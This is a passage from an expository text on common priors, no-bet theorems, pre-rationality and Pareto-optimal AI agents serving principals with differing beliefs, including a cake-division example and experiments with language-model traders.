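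Samet works backwards from the parties' present beliefs to the priors that could have produced them. A party has one probability distribution for each piece of private information it might receive. Its possible priors are all the weighted averages of these distributions, where the weights are the chances of receiving each piece. These priors form a convex set, so any weighted average of two members is also a member. A common prior is one that belongs to every party's set.

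If two parties' sets of priors have no point in common, a flat surface separates them. This means there is a payoff g for each state and a number c such that the expected value of g is above c under all of the first party's priors and below c under all of the second's. The first party then expects to gain from receiving f = g − c, and the second from paying it, whatever private information they have. If the parties share a prior, no such bet exists, because f and −f cannot both have a positive expected value under the same distribution.

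In the opening example, neither party has private information, so each set is a single point. The share's payoff is g, and its price is c.

For more than two parties, Samet treats a list of priors, one for each party, as a single point in a larger space. Samet then separates the lists the parties could have from those in which all the priors are the same. Three parties may need a joint bet, because every pair can share a prior even when no prior is common to all three.

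Hellman and Pintér (2026), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, note that the equivalence can fail with infinitely many states unless further assumptions are made. They prove a version that still holds, using "acceptable" bets, from which nobody ever expects a loss and somebody sometimes expects a gain. But in infinite models, the condition that rules out acceptable bets may not correspond to any shared probability distribution, so they prefer to speak of consistent beliefs instead of a common prior.

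Even in finite models, common priors are usually fragile. Suppose two parties each see a private signal that is high or low. Each assigns one probability to the other's signal being high after seeing a high signal, and another after seeing a low one. A common prior exists only if these four numbers satisfy an exact equation, so a small change to one of them creates an agreeable bet. Hellman (2007) proves in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* that common priors are rare in this sense for most ways of dividing information between two parties.

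Even when parties have different priors, those priors limit how far they can knowingly disagree. Hellman chooses a prior for each party so that both priors give the same probability to every piece of information either party might receive. If the parties' expectations of some quantity are common knowledge, the difference between them equals the difference between that quantity's expectations under these two priors. In the opening example, that difference is 0.4. When it is zero, the parties' expectations must be equal, as in Aumann's result.

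### Parties who disagree and still decline to bet

Two parties with single priors either agree exactly or have a bet that both would take. Parties who hold sets of priors and judge each option by its worst case, as in maxmin expected utility, can disagree and still have no such bet. Suppose the first party's probabilities for an event run from 0.5 to 0.8 and the second's from 0.4 to 0.6, and they consider trading a share that pays 1 if the event happens. The first will buy only below 0.5 and sell only above 0.8, while the second will buy only below 0.4 and sell only above 0.6, so no price suits both. If the second party's probabilities ran from 0.3 to 0.4 instead, the second would sell to the first at any price between 0.4 and 0.5.

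In *Sharing Beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999) prove the general result that, for risk-averse parties whose total wealth is the same in every state, avoiding all bets is efficient exactly when the parties share at least one prior. They regard the rarity of bets in everyday life as evidence against the usual Bayesian model, which implies that people who differ even slightly about anything uncertain should bet on it.

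Hellman draws nearly the opposite lesson from financial markets, where people trade far more than they would if they shared a common prior. The difficulty of finding a partner and enforcing a bet could explain much of this contrast, because an exchange makes both easier and most private disagreements have no exchange. Neither the rarity of private bets nor the amount of market trading is therefore good evidence about which priors people hold.

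### Two mixture agents with different weights

Two mixture agents consider the same two hypotheses about the left lever from the first section. The lever pays with probability 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.3 under hypothesis 2. The first agent gives hypothesis 1 a prior weight of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.1. Both then see the lever pay four times in a row. Each payment is three times as likely under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 2, so the four together favour hypothesis 1 by 81 to 1. The first agent's odds on hypothesis 1 rise from 9 to 729, and the second's rise from 1/9 to 9.

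| Payments in a row | First agent's weight on hypothesis 1 | Second agent's weight | Prices at which both would bet on the next payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.893 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.84 to 0.899 |
| 8 | 0.99998 | 0.999 | 0.899 to 0.900 |

The range of prices at which both agents expect to gain shrinks, as merging of opinions predicts, but never disappears. Each percept multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, so the first agent's odds stay 81 times the second's as long as both hypotheses have positive weight. Their relative disagreement about hypothesis 2 even grows. The second agent considers it 9 times as likely as the first agent does at the start, and 73 times as likely after four payments.

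Aumann's theorem does not apply to these agents, because their priors differ. The third premise of the no-trade theorem does hold, since both agents expect the same payments under each hypothesis. If the agents dislike risk and can bet directly on which hypothesis is true, they can make every bet that benefits them both before the first pull, and they have no reason to bet again after seeing later payments. If they can bet only on the next payment, they may find a new bet worthwhile in every round.

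### Can rational parties have different priors?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann considers whether the theorem counts against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He finds the evidence inconclusive because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

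Critics reply that no one can point to a time when everyone had the same information. Hellman notes that people receive different sensory data from birth. Morris (1995) asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both from each individual's choices. The axioms in the second section also don't fix a mixture agent's weights, and a universal prior depends on the choice of machine.

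Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors by asking where priors come from. Hanson gives each agent a hypothetical earlier set of beliefs, a pre-prior, about which priors nature might assign to everyone. Pre-priors may differ between agents. The "pre-rationality" condition requires an agent's actual prior pᵢ to be what its pre-prior qᵢ becomes after updating on the priors that nature did assign:

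qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Suppose a gene makes one of two siblings an optimist, who gives an event a probability of 0.8, and the other a pessimist, who gives it 0.4. The optimist accepts that chance decided who got the gene, and that the event would be just as likely if the other sibling had got it. But the condition requires the optimist's pre-prior to give the event a probability of 0.8 if the optimist got the gene and 0.4 if the other sibling did. This conflicts with the optimist's belief that the event is equally likely in both cases, unless the siblings' priors for the event are equal.

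A pre-rational agent can keep an unusual prior only if it believes that the process that gave it this prior was more likely to be accurate than the ones that gave other people theirs. Hanson argues that ordinary genetics and upbringing rarely support such a belief.

The argument depends on whether reason requires pre-rationality. Wei Dai, who wrote two posts about the paper, asked what would lead a robot to become pre-rational if it already obeyed every law of probability and expected utility. Hanson replied that it is reasonable to collect constraints on rationality one at a time, without a complete method for becoming rational. Abram Demski (2018), in the discussion of *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, partly agreed, comparing the proposal to Nash's equilibrium, which Nash introduced without explaining how players would reach it. But Demski doubted that a condition on pre-priors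 can constrain agents who never reason with pre-priors.

Another objection is that a discredited prior has no obvious replacement. A commenter in the same discussion imagined that everyone rolls a die at birth for each proposition and takes a tenth of the result as a prior. A person who learns this could switch to the average of 0.35, which would reduce the expected squared error by about 0.03 because it removes the noise from the die. But the average contains no more information about whether the proposition is true.

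A mixture agent could face this problem if its designer tossed a coin to choose between two universal machines. On learning of the toss, the agent would update from its existing prior, and Bayes' rule would not require it to reach the same beliefs as an agent built on the other machine. Different priors are therefore compatible with standard Bayesian rationality. Hanson's argument adds a requirement, and those who accept it can keep different priors only by disagreeing about where the priors came from.

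### Traders with limited reasoning

Agents with a common prior may not behave as these theorems predict if they cannot do the necessary reasoning. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies two players who know the same things but have limited computing power. Each commits in advance to a block of moves, which it eventually repeats forever. The block's length represents the player's computing power. Li and Deng prove that the players can approach a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player game if both powers grow without limit and become almost, but never exactly, equal. If the powers are identical, the players may be unable to approach one.

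Matching pennies, where each win is worth 1, shows why. If one player's block has two moves and the other's has three, every move in one block meets every move in the other once over six rounds, so each player faces something like a random opponent. When the blocks are the same length, each move always meets the same opposing move. One player then earns at most 1/2 per round and could win every round by switching to another block. If players may also use blocks shorter than their maximum, one of them can always gain at least 1/3 by switching.

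Li and Deng's result shows that shared beliefs do not guarantee stable play between agents restricted to fixed patterns. They interpret the lack of an equilibrium as "trade", but the players have no private information and exchange no assets, so the result does not contradict Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) directly tests whether language models can infer what others know from the trades others make. Three models trade shares that pay 1 if the answer to a question is yes. The answer depends on three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. The traders know the rules, and their combined information always reveals the answer. An automated market maker accepts every order and can lose money, which gives the traders a reason to trade despite their common prior. In theory, the price should end at or very near the shares' true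 value.

Galanis used four versions of the task. In the easiest, each trader sees one signal, and the answer is yes if at least two of the three signals are yes. In the hardest, each trader sees the other two traders' signals, and the answer is yes only if exactly two signals are yes. All three are in fact yes, so the answer is no. The first trader sees two yeses and should set the price at 0.5, and the second should leave it there. The third also sees two yeses, and should reason that the second trader would have moved the price to 1 if the remaining signal had been no. Because the price did not change, the third trader should conclude that all three signals are yes and move the price to 0.

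The first experiment, in January 2026, used eight models in 1,772 markets. In the median market, the price of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, about 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the hardest. Letting the traders post public messages made no significant difference. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the true value.

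| Version | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, only 10.4% of the April models' markets ended confidently wrong, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams, but 66% ended near 0.5 without finding the answer. The models of spring 2026 often failed to draw the inferences that Aumann's theorem and the no-trade theorem assume agents will draw. When agents like these want to bet against each other, one may have missed what the other's offer reveals, so their willingness to bet is weak evidence that their priors differ.

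## One agent acting for parties who disagree

Two parties who disagree about the facts can build or buy an agent together, as when a couple shares a household robot or two countries share an AI system. The parties an agent acts for are its principals, and each has its own beliefs and utility function. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for at least one principal and worse for none, with each principal judging by its own beliefs. When the principals disagree, such a policy usually contains bets between them, and an agent that follows it behaves like an agent with a mixture belief.

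### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to combine the wishes of people who share the same beliefs. Suppose that each person maximises expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from a constant. An agent with two principals can therefore maximise the expected value of

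w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

with weights that never change, and the principals only have to bargain over the weights.

The theorem requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) consider this restrictive, because people who all want peace and prosperity still disagree about how to get them.

### Dividing a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show with an example that fixed weights fail when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that can give a whole cake to either of them or give each of them half. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change their mind.

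| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always halve the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Toss a fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Give a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob | 27 | 27 |

The colour-dependent policy is a bet on the colour, with the cake as the stake. Both principals prefer it to splitting the cake in half because each expects to win.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30r, halving it is worth 20, and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 30(1 − r). The robot halves every cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives every cake to Alice if r is higher, and gives every cake to Bob if r is lower. If r is 2/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Alice are tied, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Bob would never get more than half. If r is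 1/3, the tie is between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, and Alice would never get more than half. No fixed weight therefore gives both of them an expected 27.

### Why the weights must shift

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes how the weights have to change. The proof begins by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. The robot has three possible actions for each of the two colours, which makes nine deterministic policies. It can also draw a random number at the start and follow one of these policies from then on, so it can reach every weighted average of the nine points. The points it can reach form a convex polygon or, with more principals, a convex polytope. Five of the nine policies are corners on the upper right edge of the polygon:

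| Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects | Best when Alice's starting weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 0.95 |
| All to Alice | Halve | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Halve | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 0.05 |

A Pareto-optimal policy must lie on this edge, since from any other point the robot could move to one that is better for one principal and no worse for the other. Through any point on the edge we can draw a straight line that has the whole polygon on one side. The coefficients of the line are the weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, and the policy maximises

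w₁ × Alice's expected utility + w₂ × Bob's expected utility

After scaling the weights to add up to one, we can read this sum as the value of the policy in a single decision problem, where a hidden coin toss selects Alice's model with probability w₁ or Bob's with probability w₂. The selected model determines both how the world behaves and which utility function counts. This is a mixture like the one in the first section, with the principals' models as the candidates.

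A policy that is optimal in a single decision problem takes the best available action after every history that can occur. Let νⱼ(h) be the probability that principal j's model gives to the percepts in the history h, with the actions held fixed. Let Eⱼ(h, a) be the utility that principal j then expects from action a, by principal j's own beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

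w₁ν₁(h) E₁(h, a) + w₂ν₂(h) E₂(h, a)

Each principal's weight is multiplied by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has observed. If the principals have the same beliefs, the factors ν₁(h) and ν₂(h) are equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it is worth 10, and giving it all to Bob is worth 1.5.

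### Weights and probabilities of zero

Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of this kind, but a policy that maximises such a sum may not be Pareto-optimal if a weight is zero. Suppose the robot also has a pie that only Bob likes. If Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is 0, throwing the pie away maximises the weighted sum just as well as giving it to Bob. But throwing it away is not Pareto-optimal, because Bob could have had the pie without making Alice worse off. Critch and Russell overlook this case when they state that the two conditions are equivalent. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) avoids the problem with a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both principals. Under that definition, throwing the pie away is Pareto-optimal.

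With the stronger definition, the solution is to require every weight to be positive. Any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, by the one-line proof in the fourth section. Conversely, when the achievable points form a polytope, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some sum with positive weights. For example, giving Alice every cake maximises the sum when her weight is 1 and also when it is 0.96, but in the second case Bob has a weight of 0.04, so he must get the pie.

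If a principal gave zero probability to something that then happens, that principal permanently loses all weight. The agent then has no reason to help them, even when doing so would leave the others no worse off. If every principal ruled out what happened, the expression is zero for every action and the theorem allows the agent to do anything, so the principals would need to agree on a default.

### How much disagreement it takes

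Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives red a probability of q while Bob gives green a probability of q. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice has a share q of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 30q and halving it is worth 20, so she gets all of it only if q is above 2/3. If q is 0.6, the robot halves the cake despite the disagreement, because betting would give each principal an expected utility of only 18.

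The threshold exists because the first half of the cake is worth 20 and the second half only 10. If a whole cake were worth 40, any disagreement would lead to a bet. There is also no threshold if the robot can cut the cake anywhere and each principal's utility is the logarithm of their portion. Alice's portion of a red cake is then q, so the principals divide the cake as Kelly bettors would divide their money.

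Small disagreements can have large effects over time, because influence moves to whoever predicts better, as it does among traders in a market. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, Alice expects 70% of the cakes to be red, Bob expects 50%, and Alice is right. Each red cake multiplies the odds in Alice's favour by 1.4, and each green one multiplies them by 0.6. After 100 cakes, 70 of them red, the odds are about 3,700 to 1, and Alice gets the whole of every cake. Bob would have agreed to this arrangement at the start, because he expected about 50 red cakes, which would put the odds at about 6,100 to 1 in his favour.

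### Priorities that behave like beliefs

A shared agent treats its parties the way a mixture agent treats its hypotheses. Each party influences the agent's actions in proportion to its weight, and gains or loses weight by Bayes' rule.

| | Mixture agent | Shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the weights apply to | Candidate environments | Principals |
| Meaning of a weight | Degree of belief | Priority |
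| Utility function | The same for every candidate | Different for each principal |
| Source of the starting weights | A prior | A bargain |

A shared agent's weights are not beliefs, even though they change in the same way. If Alice multiplied all her utilities by ten, the agent would have to divide her weight relative to Bob's by ten to keep the same policy, but this change of units wouldn't affect how likely the cake is to be red.

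Critch calls the hidden coin a fiction that links facts with values. In this fiction, either Alice is right about how the world works and the agent ought to serve her, or Bob is right and the agent ought to serve him. Critch speculates that a person with such a mixture of outlooks might experience a shift in the weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

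Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea in a small grid world simulating a frozen lake. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would go as intended. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 0.2 chance of taking the agent to a different neighbouring square than intended. The agent could always see where it was. It followed a policy calculated by an approximate planning method from 331 sample belief states.

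In a world where every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in the first principal's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, the odds had grown by a factor of about 6, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed, which the first principal had considered impossible. That principal's weight therefore fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

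Desai and colleagues also estimated how much the losing principal still expected to gain at each step of both runs. From each step, they ran 100 simulations using that principal's own model of the world. In the world without slips, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first principal expected to gain little after the first slip.

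The experiment illustrates the theorem but is too small to show how well the method would work in practice. It used one simple environment, and the researchers supplied the principals' beliefs and utilities. In the reviews NIPS published with the paper (2018), one reviewer wanted tests where the agent could not see the full state of the world, since the theory covers such cases.

### Will the loser honour the bet?

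The researchers ran the simulations because a principal who expects little from the agent may be tempted to end the cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob can each cancel the arrangement after seeing the cake, and cancelling leaves each of them with something worth 10. Bob would cancel whenever the cake was red, and Alice whenever it was green, so the bet would be worth only 10 to each of them. They would do better to agree to halve the cake, since neither would cancel that. Because they can't commit themselves to the bet, each is 7 worse off.

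The principals also need a reason to join. Always giving the whole cake to Alice is Pareto-optimal, but Bob has no reason to agree to it. The weights also may not determine a single policy. If Alice's weight is 9/11, a policy from which Alice expects 29 and Bob expects 18 is as good as one from which each expects 27, and so is any random mixture of the two. If Bob could get 20 on his own, he would accept a mixture only if it gave the second policy a probability of at least 2/9.

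Critch argues for Pareto optimality on practical grounds. If a shared agent could make one party better off without making the others worse off, but its policy doesn't do so, that party may prefer to build its own agent. For countries with powerful AI systems, this could lead to an arms race that leaves less time for safety. But in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said that the theorem does not describe how a shared agent ought to behave. A principal with inaccurate beliefs loses a small bet at every step, and may have joined only because of those beliefs. Critch would add fairness as a constraint and have the principals share information, but had no formula for balancing fairness against cooperation. One of the NIPS reviewers also doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer one.

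### Misreported beliefs

A principal can sometimes gain by misreporting its beliefs to the agent. Another NIPS reviewer suggested that the design removes this motive, because a principal gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well, but the cake example is a counterexample. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights and Alice, who is 90% sure of red, reports a probability of 50%. If Bob is honest, a red cake still shifts enough weight to Alice for her to get all of it. But a green cake leaves her with 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36% of the weight, which is enough for her to get half the cake. She expects 29 instead of 27, and Bob expects 18.

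| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27 for Alice, 27 for Bob | 18 for Alice, 29 for Bob |
| Alice reports 50% | 29 for Alice, 18 for Bob | 20 for Alice, 20 for Bob |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each principal does better by understating their confidence, whatever the other does, and if both do so they lose the benefit of the bet. The problem remains if the robot can cut the cake anywhere instead of choosing among three options. With logarithmic utility, Alice then does best against an honest Bob by reporting about 63%.

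The reviewer's point matters more over long periods. By Alice's own beliefs, an honest report maximises the expected growth in the logarithm of her odds against Bob, so the loss from a false report accumulates with each observation. Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem and notes that principals may also exaggerate how well they could do alone.

The theorem also assumes that the principals have already learned what they can from each other. Critch suggests that if Bob has evidence that Alice has not seen, she might trade some of her weight for it.

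### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to halving, Alice because she expects red and Bob because he expects green. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to endorse the shared preference. He objects that the Pareto principle depends only on people's preferences, not on their reasons for them. His objection does not assume that anyone is irrational.

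Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both are at least 85% sure of winning. They cannot both be right, and if they shared the same belief about the outcome, at least one would refuse to fight. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel should be prevented.

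The cake bet has the same structure. If red has probability p, Alice's expected utility from the bet is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p), for a total of 30. Halving the cake gives them 20 each, for a total of 40. The bet's total is lower because the winner gains 10 from the second half of the cake while the loser gives up 20. So no value of p makes both of them better off betting than halving.

A policy can have the same problem even if nobody thinks of it as a bet. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary town where everyone favours renovating the pedestrian mall. Half the residents expect the renovation to bring crowds of tourists and want the business. The other half expect the mall to become more pleasant without getting more crowded. If the residents have discussed the plan thoroughly, they all know that half of them will be disappointed and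 disagree only about which half.

Critch's argument and Mongin's are compatible, because Critch asks which policies the parties would accept and Mongin asks which policies an outsider should recommend. The designer of a shared agent has to answer both questions, since the designer proposes the policy and the parties decide whether to accept it.

Spurious unanimity also underlies a series of impossibility theorems dating back to 1979, which Nakamura (2026) summarises in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* If people have different beliefs and sufficiently varied tastes, a planner who maximises expected utility with one set of probabilities and one utility function cannot follow every unanimous preference without adopting one person's preferences. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this result because the hidden coin links each principal's utilities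 to that principal's beliefs, so the agent has no single utility function that applies whatever the facts are.

### Pareto conditions that exclude bets

Gilboa and colleagues respond by restricting the Pareto principle. They require a planner to be indifferent between two options when everyone else is, but only if everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the planner's probabilities are a linear combination of the individuals' probabilities and the planner's utility function is a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions. Further conditions ensure that the coefficients are not negative.

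With equal weights, such a planner gives red a probability of 0.5 and halves the cake. It can still learn, by averaging the principals' models once and then updating the mixture by Bayes' rule. If Alice predicts better over many cakes, the planner comes to share her forecasts. But the weights on the utilities stay fixed, so Alice gets no more cake for predicting better.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that people may agree on probabilities only because they have not pooled their private information. Suppose Alice knows that the state of the world is x or y, Bob knows that it is x or z, and each considers their two possibilities equally likely, so both give x a probability of 1/2. If a project would make each of them gain 3 when the state is not x and lose 1 when it is, both support it. Yet their combined information shows that the state is x, so both are certain to lose 1.

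Other proposals keep the requirement that everyone expects to gain and add a second test. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) also requires that everyone would expect to gain under some single shared belief. Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu (2021) count an agreement only if each party would still agree when using any other party's beliefs. Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues require an improvement under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs.

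| Criterion | Is the cake bet an improvement on halving? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto | Yes, each expects 27 instead of 20 |
| One shared belief must favour it for everyone | No, such a belief does not exist |
| It must survive an exchange of beliefs | No, Alice would expect 3 by Bob's beliefs |
| Every average of the beliefs must favour it for everyone | No, someone always loses |

Rejecting the bet does not make halving better for everyone. Alice and Bob both do better by halving only if the true probability of red is between 1/3 and 2/3, but the averages of their beliefs range from 0.1 to 0.9. Brunnermeier and colleagues handle such cases by comparing weighted sums of the parties' utilities. With equal weights, halving gives the larger sum under every belief, 40 compared with 30. But this requires deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, which the Pareto principle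 was meant to avoid.

Blume and colleagues prove that if two people have different beliefs and both consume something, an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs cannot be Pareto-optimal under the true distribution, whatever it is. But finding a better allocation may require knowing the true distribution. In one of their examples, two traders have logarithmic utility, and one gives an event a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4. They trade until each owns 60% of the goods in the state they consider more likely. An equal split would be better for both only if the true probability were between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, one of the traders gains from the bet. Blume and colleagues find no criterion fully convincing. Instead, they ask over how wide a range of possible truths a given restriction on trade would help.

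### When the principals are unsure themselves

A principal may hold a set of priors instead of exact probabilities. In 2016, Eric Danan and colleagues studied people who prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good under every prior in their set. A planner who follows every preference these people all share can give each of them positive weight only if all their sets have at least one prior in common.

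Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious unanimity can arise even when people have the same set of priors. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob −70 in state A and 30 in state B. Both consider every probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform would give Ann an expected 10 if the probability were 0.8, and would give Bob the same if it were 0.2. Yet the reform's total utility is −40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a planner who must respect every shared refusal of this kind can generally count only one person's tastes, unless the people counted all have the same single prior.

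Kurata and Nakamura avoid this result by applying the rule only where people agree about which outcomes are better. The planner must then consider every combination of priors. Suppose the reform gives Ann and Bob 30 each in state A and −70 each in state B, and that Ann's probabilities for state A run from 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's from 0.2 to 0.3. Neither judges the reform to be at least as good as the status quo. A planner whose only probability for state A was 0.8 would favour it, and Danan and colleagues' corresponding rule allows such a planner. Kurata and Nakamura's rule does not, though it would allow a planner with any single probability from 0.3 to 0.6. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), they prove a similar result for people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes.

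Nakamura's own 2026 paper covers people who find some priors more plausible than others. Overlapping sets of priors are then not enough, and a planner who follows every unanimous preference must ignore someone's preferences unless everyone considers the same prior most plausible. If Alice's most plausible probability for red is 0.50 and Bob's is 0.51, the planner cannot give weight to both, however similar their views are otherwise. Nakamura points out that in 2008 economists found the same condition for trade. When total wealth is certain, cautious traders with graded beliefs of a similar kind must share a most plausible prior to reach an efficient allocation without betting.
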